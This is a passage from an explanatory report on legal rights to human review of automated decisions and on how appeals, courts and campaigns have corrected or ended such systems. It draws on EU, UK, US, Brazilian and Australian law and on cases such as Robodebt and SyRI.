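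A fine this large gives other companies a strong reason to put people in charge of such decisions, but it does much less for the drivers who complained. The money goes to the state, and the authority imposed the fine about four years after the end of the period it investigated. A driver who lost an account in 2019 has to seek reinstatement or compensation for lost earnings separately.

### The Platform Work Directive

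The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives these workers more specific rights. It covers people who work through apps and websites, whether or not they are employees, and it applies to decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain and review a decision by having an employee approve it.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must name a person the worker can discuss it with. The worker can then request a review, and the company has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply.

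If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must rectify it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include modifying the software or ending its use. This goes much further than Article 22, which does not require a company to change anything after a successful challenge. The directive also gives workers' representatives a role in evaluating these systems, a collective right that belongs with other workplace powers.

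The duty to rectify still depends on someone finding an infringement. A driver has a strong case if the company closed her account because it mistook her for someone else. A driver who simply disagrees with a lawful rule, such as a minimum customer rating of 4.6, may get a prompt, well-reasoned letter confirming that the account will stay closed. The company conducts the review in both cases, and the driver has to go to a court or regulator if the company refuses to admit a mistake.

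Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The number of the 27 that met the deadline will become clearer as they notify the European Commission of their laws, but some were far behind. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported on 28 September that the German government had published no draft. Three days earlier, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had asked it to present a bill. With nine weeks left, Germany was very unlikely to finish in time. *From gig to guarantee*, an article by the law firm CMS written before the deadline, reported that Hungary had not taken any steps to put the directive into law.

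People generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. A driver in a country that is late in doing so would still have Article 22, which applies directly, but could not rely on the two-week deadlines or the duty to rectify.

### Rights that lawmakers cut back

Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, originally let people request that a natural person review a decision made solely by automated means. A presidential decree removed the words "natural person" that December. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and Congress did not override the veto. The government argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit risk analysis, reducing the supply of credit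 and raising its price.

Brazilians kept a right to review, but software can carry out the review. This could still help the woman with the stranger's debt on her file, since recalculating her score with corrected data would give her 620 points. It would not help someone whose data were accurate but whose situation the software could not take into account, such as a person who missed payments while in hospital, because the same rules applied to the same facts would produce the same refusal. The argument about cost has some force, since a lender that makes thousands of small loans may earn less on each than an hour of an employee's time costs. But the lender would have had to provide human reviews only to people who requested them, so the expense would have depended on the number of requests.

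The United Kingdom kept the right to human intervention but relaxed the limits on when software may decide alone. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Operators no longer need explicit consent, an authorising law or a contract that requires automation before they automate most significant decisions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted. Operators must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

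A British bank can therefore automate all its loan refusals without arguing that it needs to, as long as it reviews the ones people challenge. Supporters of the change could point out that an applicant keeps every right she would use after a refusal. But people must now notice a problem and complain to be protected, whereas the old rule protected them even if they did nothing. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means, so a later government could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

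In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the US. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions about matters such as a job, a loan or housing, with human review if "technically feasible". It made an exception where an appeal would not be in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger their life. Companies objected that the law as a whole was too complex, and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block it. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new statute, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

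The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, offers "meaningful human review and reconsideration" only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the earlier wording, few companies could have claimed that human review was technically impossible, because almost any company can arrange for a person to reread an application. A company can much more easily argue that review costs too much. That argument will be most plausible for low-cost decisions made in large numbers, which companies also have the most reason to automate.

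The new law is stronger than Article 22 in other respects. The law firm summary *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, from Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes it. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. People can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not the predictions or scores a system produced from it. In the loan example, the bank would have to remove the stranger's debt on request but would not have to change the score of 540, so the woman would still need the review.

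Large areas fall outside the law. It excludes fraud-prevention software, so it probably wouldn't cover a case like that of the drivers Uber suspected of fraud. It generally treats insurers as compliant if they already come under Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms, and it exempts most healthcare organisations from nearly all its requirements.

If a company wrongly denies someone a review, that person cannot sue under the new law, and could not have sued under the old one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. Davis Wright Tremaine notes an exception for companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general can act against a company that refuses reviews to thousands of people, but has little reason to spend months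 on one person's loan.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about housing, jobs, education and healthcare. A company must generally let people opt out and have the decision made without the technology. But it does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

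Suppose a letting company receives 10,000 applications a year and its software rejects 3,000. If 5% of all applicants opted out of the automated decision, staff would have to assess 500 applications by hand. If the company offered an appeal instead and 5% of the rejected applicants used it, staff would have to review only 150. The company chooses which to offer, so it has a good reason to prefer the appeal unless far more people would use it.

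Applicants might prefer an opt-out to an appeal, because an opt-out works before the decision and they do not have to show that anything went wrong. This is a considerable advantage for someone looking for a home, since the flat may have gone by the time an appeal succeeds. But people have to opt out before they know what the software would have decided, and some of them would have done better with it than with a prejudiced letting agent. An appeal lets them wait for the result and then challenge a particular mistake. If such challenges rarely succeed, the opt-out is worth more.

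California requires companies to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a human reviewer, though offering both would suit applicants best. For some decisions about hiring, admissions, work assignments and pay, a company may not have to offer either if its tool works for the intended purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Colorado's older privacy law also lets people opt out of profiling used in decisions about things like loans and housing. A company can refuse if a person was sufficiently involved in the decision and the company provides certain information about how the decision was made.

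### The EU's proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the opening of Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have permitted automated decisions "only where" one of the exceptions applied, instead of starting with a right "not to be subject" to them. This rewording alone would have changed little, because a rule that allows something only in listed cases still forbids it in all others.

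A change to the contract exception mattered more. The Commission's text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let an operator treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its refusals without explaining why the officers did not make those decisions. An accompanying note would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare those methods with human judgement.

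In a position paper, European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of campaign groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission presented the change as a clarification that would give companies legal certainty. Both descriptions are partly right, because the proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision but would have removed one of the main arguments for having a person make the decision.

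Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first seemed to reject the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft from February 2026 that appeared to have dropped it. By April the change had partly returned. The Council of the EU's explanatory note for negotiators, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a compromise that kept the ban, its limited exceptions and the language of individual rights, but included a recital stating that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create rules, so this was a milder version of the Commission's proposal. A further draft of 27 May (Council of the EU, 2026) again included the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

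The Council agreed its negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Public discussion of the agreement focused on cookies, the definition of personal data and the use of such data to train AI. White's summary of the main amendments, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, but the Council may still have changed it. The April and May drafts show the direction in which governments were moving, but not necessarily what the October text provides.

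The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. A June draft report from two of its committees largely kept the protections against automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until one takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, and a bank whose staff could have decided on a loan still has to justify leaving the decision to software.

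## How well appeals correct wrong decisions

A right to human review helps people only if they appeal and win. The share of an operator's wrong decisions that appeals correct is therefore the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those 50 appeals succeed, 40 people get their benefit and 960 do not. Perfect hearings would help only ten more people, those who appealed and lost. Doubling the share who appeal, with the same success rate, would help another 40.

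### Refusals of medical care in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover about 33 million people under Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Patients in these plans often need the insurer's approval before treatment such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Only 11.5% of those refusals were appealed, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones that were. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals (9.3%), and about 3.7 million remained in place.

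Insurers use AI to review only some of these requests, and the federal data do not separate those from the rest. The figures show how often people appeal when the stakes are high, and they vary widely between insurers and programmes. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior approval for only a few services, and KFF has appeal figures for it from 2022.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
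|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, all services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Appeals about medical equipment succeeded more than twice as often as those about ambulances, yet they reversed a much smaller share of refusals because hardly anyone made them.

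### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. They are more likely to have a strong case, a doctor willing to write a letter, or a lot to lose. So we can't conclude from the first row that insurers get four refusals in five wrong.

Suppose the invented agency made 10,000 refusals in total, including the 1,000 wrong ones. Fifty of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 40 win. Ten rightly refused people also appeal, and all ten lose. The agency loses 40 of 60 appeals, an overturn rate of 67%, although only 10% of its refusals were wrong.

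The Medicare Advantage figures are compatible with almost any error rate. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, then the 9.3% of refusals they reversed were wrong and the 2.2% they upheld on appeal were right. The other 88.5% were not appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. Even the lower figure may be too high, since some original requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork, as KFF points out. An insurer that refused an incomplete request and then approved a complete one might have been right both times, though the patient still had to wait.

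An operator can measure its error rate only by checking a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody challenged. EU law already requires something similar of online platforms. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that platforms must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and how they calculated them. The required figures include precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught).

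A low error rate can still leave a very large number of people with a good reason to appeal. TikTok told the EU that 97.6% of its automated removals were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, a trade press article. TikTok removed about 112 million items over the period, 93.8% of them through automated systems. If the other 2.4% of automated removals were all mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions. Counting every removal that nobody appealed as accurate, for instance, would hide most of the mistakes.

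### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge a platform when it removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up something they reported. They can first complain to the platform for free. The European Commission reported in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that users had appealed 165 million decisions this way and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. The rate may be rising. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculated from the largest platforms' own reports that they had at least partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. That total excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the outcomes.

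A court could not have handled a thousandth of the nearly 50 million reversals made in two years. But the Commission did not publish the total number of moderation decisions alongside these figures, so they show how often appeals succeeded but not how often users appealed. The share of wrong removals that users never challenged remains unknown.

A user who is unhappy with the platform's answer can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith. The largest set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where they could see the disputed content. In one of these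 disagreements, Facebook had removed a nude photograph by a Czech photographer even though the subject's nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photograph about three months after the photographer complained.

In most cases, staff at Appeals Centre Europe never saw the content. Platforms failed to send it in 7,378 cases, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible people asked the centre to review a suspension, and it was able to review fewer than 150. The others generally won by default, but platforms could ignore those rulings. The centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

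Whether a favourable ruling achieves anything depends mainly on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Two of the writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms obeying it, but that interest can't explain such a wide gap between companies under the same law.

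When rulings are advisory, the number of corrected decisions also depends on how often the agency follows them. If the agency in the example followed half of its appeal body's rulings, the 40 successful appeals would correct 20 decisions.

### How well people review automated decisions

The success of an appeal also depends on whether the reviewer can recognise a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Some ban decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff may reject its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee the software effectively, and that people mostly cannot. Studies find that staff tend to defer to software and often override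 it in the wrong cases.

Green argues that human oversight that fails can be worse than none. It gives an agency a reason to adopt a faulty tool, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors, and it shifts the blame to junior staff when the errors get through. He would require an agency to show evidence that its staff can oversee the tool, and the agency could not use the tool until that evidence had been democratically reviewed and approved, which would amount to a public veto over adoption.

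The best evidence about overriding software's recommendations comes from courts. In many US cities, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score and a recommendation based on it, and may depart from both. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges in one large city improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. They compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm alone had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

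Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people whom only the lenient judge released to help estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

Researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, and most of these departures were no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. This suggests that review can work if the reviewer has good information and knows how to use it, but that giving someone the authority to say no isn't enough to make them a good reviewer.

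A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, points to a different conclusion about the software. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared cases in which a judge saw a risk score with cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. The two studies used different tools, courts and measures of success, so neither shows that people or algorithms are better in general. Together, they make it hard to defend a law that treats any human review as an adequate safeguard.

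Reviewers find it especially hard to notice a bias that runs through many decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated AI recommendations in which 528 people chose job candidates. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants also favoured it, up to 90% of the time. Professionals may do no better. When Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions, the staff were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair.

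All these people saw the software's advice before anyone had complained about it. Someone hearing an appeal has an advantage, because the applicant can point to the mistake and bring new evidence. In the loan example, the woman could show that the unpaid debt belonged to a stranger. But bias, like the software faults in Arkansas, is hard to detect from one person's file.

### Robodebt

Appeal hearings in Australia found the same built-in fault hundreds of times in Robodebt, a federal scheme to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme calculated debts.

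Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared that total with the income the person had reported and asked them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not answer, or the system did not accept their answer, it divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

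A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her employer would report A$13,000, which the software might spread over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. She would then appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight when she had told the government she earned nothing, and the system would demand some of her benefits back. Early in the scheme, it usually also added a 10% penalty.

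Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the person or their employer. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although a government website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the trials in 2015, so the government could have foreseen that most would get an averaged debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had one, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system.

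Fewer people appealed because many letters went to old addresses and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Those who did appeal went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could set a debt aside. The commission counted 431 first-level decisions made between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. Kyrou (2024), the judge who headed the tribunal, reports these figures in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

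Appellants therefore won on this point about 79% of the time, close to the rate in the invented agency. But the government eventually refunded about 381,000 people. Even if each of the 431 decisions concerned a different person, the tribunal corrected about one debt for every 880 people later refunded.

A tribunal ruling on 8 March 2017 should have ended the scheme. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and he ordered the government to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay records. He had invited the government to attend and had put specific legal questions to it, but its written submissions left two of them unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. The government's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, and the government did not tell other tribunal members about the ruling when the same issue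 came up again.

The government generally obeyed the tribunal in the cases it ruled on but kept using averaging in all the others. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commission's finding that officials accepted the rulings as correct, openly or tacitly, but implemented them "only as far as was convenient". They felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning because some members had accepted averaging. The proper way to settle the disagreement was to appeal to the tribunal's higher level, but hearings there usually led to published decisions, whereas first-level hearings and decisions were private. In 2018 the government dropped one such appeal after a lawyer warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

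Other checks on Robodebt also failed. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, senior officials first withheld that advice and then gave a false explanation of it. Ministers used the resulting report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In August 2018 a private law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and officials left the advice in draft.

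Two cases in the Federal Court, whose judgments are public, changed the government's position in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the government's lawyers advised that it could either defend averaging or recalculate the debt to zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, which completely reversed the decision for the person concerned but was also a way to avoid a ruling that would protect everyone else. However, the government also asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion, which confirmed in September that averaged data alone could not establish a debt.

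The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. Recipients began a class action the same day. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. No court had ordered the government to suspend the scheme, but it stopped because it could no longer expect to win in open court.

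### When reversal can replace a power to halt

Reversal suits unrelated mistakes. The loan applicant needs only a corrected file and a new decision, and stopping all lending would needlessly hurt other applicants. Reversal can also deal with a fault built into a system if one successful appeal changes every similar decision. If a single error caused all 1,000 wrong refusals in the invented agency, one ruling that the agency had to apply to everyone would correct all of them, compared with 40 if the ruling were applied to one person at a time at the earlier rates.

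Australia has tried to spread tribunal rulings in this way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important welfare rulings and telling senior officials about them. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can make an agency attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about faults that recur across cases. A senior panel can also issue guidance decisions that most other members must consider.

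Kyrou believed that these powers would have made the tribunal deal with Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, because secrecy had protected the scheme and the new tribunal is less secretive. But guidance decisions do not strictly bind other members. Kyrou also acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a guidance decision by settling with the person who appealed, as the government tried to do in *Masterton*. The president could then alert ministers but could not stop the scheme.

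The government soon showed that it could still decline to follow a tribunal. In August 2024, shortly before the change, a ruling by the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating another set of welfare debts. In October the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). Unlike the Robodebt rulings, this disagreement was public, so people with such debts could at least find out about it. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individuals better and may help with faults that affect many people, but do little about the deeper causes of harm from automated welfare decisions.

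Even a ruling that binds the operator in every case takes time. In 2023–24 the tribunal took a median of 16 weeks to resolve welfare cases. Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week at its launch, so at that rate it would have sent another 320,000 during a case of that length. A power to suspend the scheme while the tribunal examined averaging would have prevented much of that harm. The commission recommended the narrower protection of normally pausing debt collection while someone disputes the debt. This would have helped only the people who appealed, and far more people never did.

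Suspending Robodebt would also have delayed repayment by people who did owe money. The government could have recovered those debts later, after staff had checked the payslips, though it would have lost some savings. People who paid debts they did not owe waited years for a refund.

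## How whole systems have been suspended or ended

Many operators have ended AI systems without being ordered to, after people with no authority over the systems made them embarrassing, expensive or legally risky to keep. The Australian government did this with Robodebt.

### Pressure and power

News reports may describe any of four outcomes as the end of a system. In the invented city that gives housing benefit claimants a fraud score, the benefits office could suspend the score while auditors check it, then switch it back on. It could cancel the score, but a later administration could buy another. The city council could ban fraud scores, and the office could not use one again unless the rules changed. Or the office could redesign the score, perhaps by leaving out data about changing wages, and keep scoring claimants. Of these, only the ban would restrict what the office could do later.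 In Arkansas, for example, care recipients won a suspension of the RUGs algorithm and then got a different one.

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically, and many of the accusations were false. The agency stopped doing this in 2015, after pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring that people, rather than software, detect fraud, which prevented the agency from resuming the automatic accusations.

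People outside an operator can get a system suspended or ended through pressure or through power. Pressure makes the operator want to stop, for example because of bad publicity or the work of answering complaints, while power forces it to stop. One can tell which was used in a particular case by asking what would have happened if the operator had put up with the criticism.

Public pressure can stop a system quickly, but governments can also resist it. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting software that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press reported on it. A US senator asked the department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story appeared the department decided to halt the pilot, according to Johnson and colleagues. Neither the reporters nor the senator had the power to order this. Jordan's government faced similar criticism of an algorithm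 that allocates cash to poor families, but it refused to release the indicators of poverty the algorithm used and was still running the system when Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024.

### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 cases in which a government paused, cancelled or banned an automated system. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, looked for cases between February and September 2020 by asking experts in several countries and running keyword searches of news reports, government documents and websites. Thirty-three of the cases were in North America, 21 in Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half concerned policing and the courts.

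Agencies were already using 31 of the systems when they were stopped. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition. Some police forces may have used a company such as Clearview AI, which sells face searches, to try the technology before it was banned, so the number of truly pre-emptive bans could be lower.

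For each case, the researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced the decision. These were the six most common.

| Factor | Cases (of 61) | Pressure or power? |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | Usually neither: the operator changes its own mind |
| Civil society critique or protest | 26 | Pressure |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | Pressure |
| Legal action | 19 | Power, if a court or legislature acts |
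| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | Usually neither |
| Critical government review | 12 | Either, depending on the reviewer's authority |

The full list adds up to 147 factors, an average of 2.4 per case. One factor often led to another, which a table that lists protest, review and doubts about effectiveness separately cannot show. In Los Angeles, a residents' group called the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition researched two predictive policing programmes and asked the police department's inspector general to review them. The inspector general found a range of problems, and the department suspended one programme in 2019 and stopped using the other in 2020.

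"Legal action" also covers both city council bans and legal challenges. Nine of the 19 cases were bans, passed after years of campaigning by civil society groups. Of the ten legal challenges, eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the agency dropped the system before the court reviewed it. This does not mean that someone who sues has an 80% chance of winning, because when a lawsuit fails, the system usually keeps running and would not appear in a collection of cancelled systems.

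The same problem affects the figures for protest. Civil society groups had criticised 26 of the 61 systems, or 43%. If they had also criticised 43% of the systems that governments kept, protest would have made no visible difference. If they had criticised only 5% of those, protest would look very effective. Nobody can make this comparison, because most governments do not publish a list of the systems they use. The study also cannot show how often governments cancel systems.

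The search method probably overstated the media's role too, since a case that reporters had covered was much easier to find than one an agency had quietly dropped. Officials also have reasons to present a cancellation as a technical matter. For example, an agency that fears a lawsuit may prefer to say that its software did not perform well enough.

The collection shows that governments can manage without systems they have already adopted, in areas including policing, benefits and child protection. In some cases, officials sought criticism before committing to a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg trialled a predictive policing system for four years, commissioned an independent review, and then decided against it. In Boston, school officials used an algorithm to make bus pick-up times fairer across neighbourhoods but didn't consult parents first. After parents protested at the disruption,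 officials scrapped the schedules and started working with parents on new ones.

### How forty campaigns unfolded

Johnson and colleagues examined campaigns against 40 algorithms, 24 of which operators had abandoned. Because the collection includes failures, it can reveal more about what helps a campaign than successes alone could. The researchers drew the cases from research articles, AI incident databases, and conversations with experts, then built a timeline of each from public records. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough documentation, so the 60% success rate does not predict how other campaigns will fare. They also counted a product used by dozens of police departments as abandoned if even one department dropped it, which raises the rate.

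The campaigns passed through six phases, though some skipped or repeated a phase. They began with discovery, when people learned that a system existed or did harm. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before a public report revealed it. In the diagnosis phase, critics gathered evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed care algorithm would affect them.

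Critics then spread what they had found, which Johnson and colleagues call dissemination, and tried to get the operator to talk with them. Operators sometimes first denied the problem. When an Instagram user described a harmful exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an association vice-president accused her of lying. The executive withdrew the accusation after other users objected, and the association later took the chatbot down. Zoom responded to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin only after a tweet about the problem went viral. It then invited the person who had posted the tweet to a private call. Disputes that ended in private were much less likely to lead to a fix or to the end of the system.

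In the decision phase, the operator repaired the algorithm, left it unchanged or abandoned it, or a court or legislature ended it. The last phase, death, covers what happened afterwards. Most operators did not revisit decisions their systems had already made. Employers, for instance, did not reconsider CVs that software had rejected. British exam boards were an exception and replaced a whole year's algorithmic grades. Vendors could also carry on elsewhere. PredPol, a predictive policing company, lost the Los Angeles police as a customer, changed its name to Geolitica a month later and kept selling to other cities.

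Consumer products were halted faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot was easier to switch off than software on which a whole benefits process depended, because without that software officials had to find another way to make the decisions. Contracts can also cause delay. Redden and colleagues describe how Indiana remained tied to a contract for an automated benefits system after the system had wrongly denied help to thousands of people, and ended up in a long court battle with the supplier, IBM. Early publicity, access for outside auditors and press coverage helped campaigners.

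Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision "from above", by someone with authority over the system, so citing their 24 cases as proof that the people in charge always make the decision would be circular. They found that in most cases, an organisation that built or used the system chose to end it. Courts and regulators ended the others much more slowly, often after several years. Lawyers for people whose care an Idaho algorithm had cut spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement.

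Voluntary shutdowns are faster partly because operators are most willing to stop when they have little to lose. An eating disorder charity can do without a chatbot more easily than a state can do without savings on Medicaid. The people who most need a court, a regulator or a binding rule are therefore those who depend on an operator determined to continue.

### A court ends SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the minister of social affairs to link their files. Software compared the linked data with a secret risk model, and analysts checked the results. The minister then sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person they should consider investigating. The government did not separately notify the people in these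 reports, although they could ask. It used the tool only in what it called problem districts.

Vervloesem (2020) reports in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that the government had introduced SyRI despite major objections from the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation. In March 2018 a coalition of privacy and human rights groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them.

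The Hague District Court (2020) ruled for the coalition on 5 February 2020, almost two years later. It accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud and could use new technology to do so. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only as far as necessary, and the court could not tell whether SyRI met that test. The law allowed agencies to use so many kinds of data that the judges found it hard to imagine any that would not qualify. No independent body reviewed a project beforehand. Because the government kept the risk model secret, nobody could check whether it singled people out for being poor or having an immigrant background.

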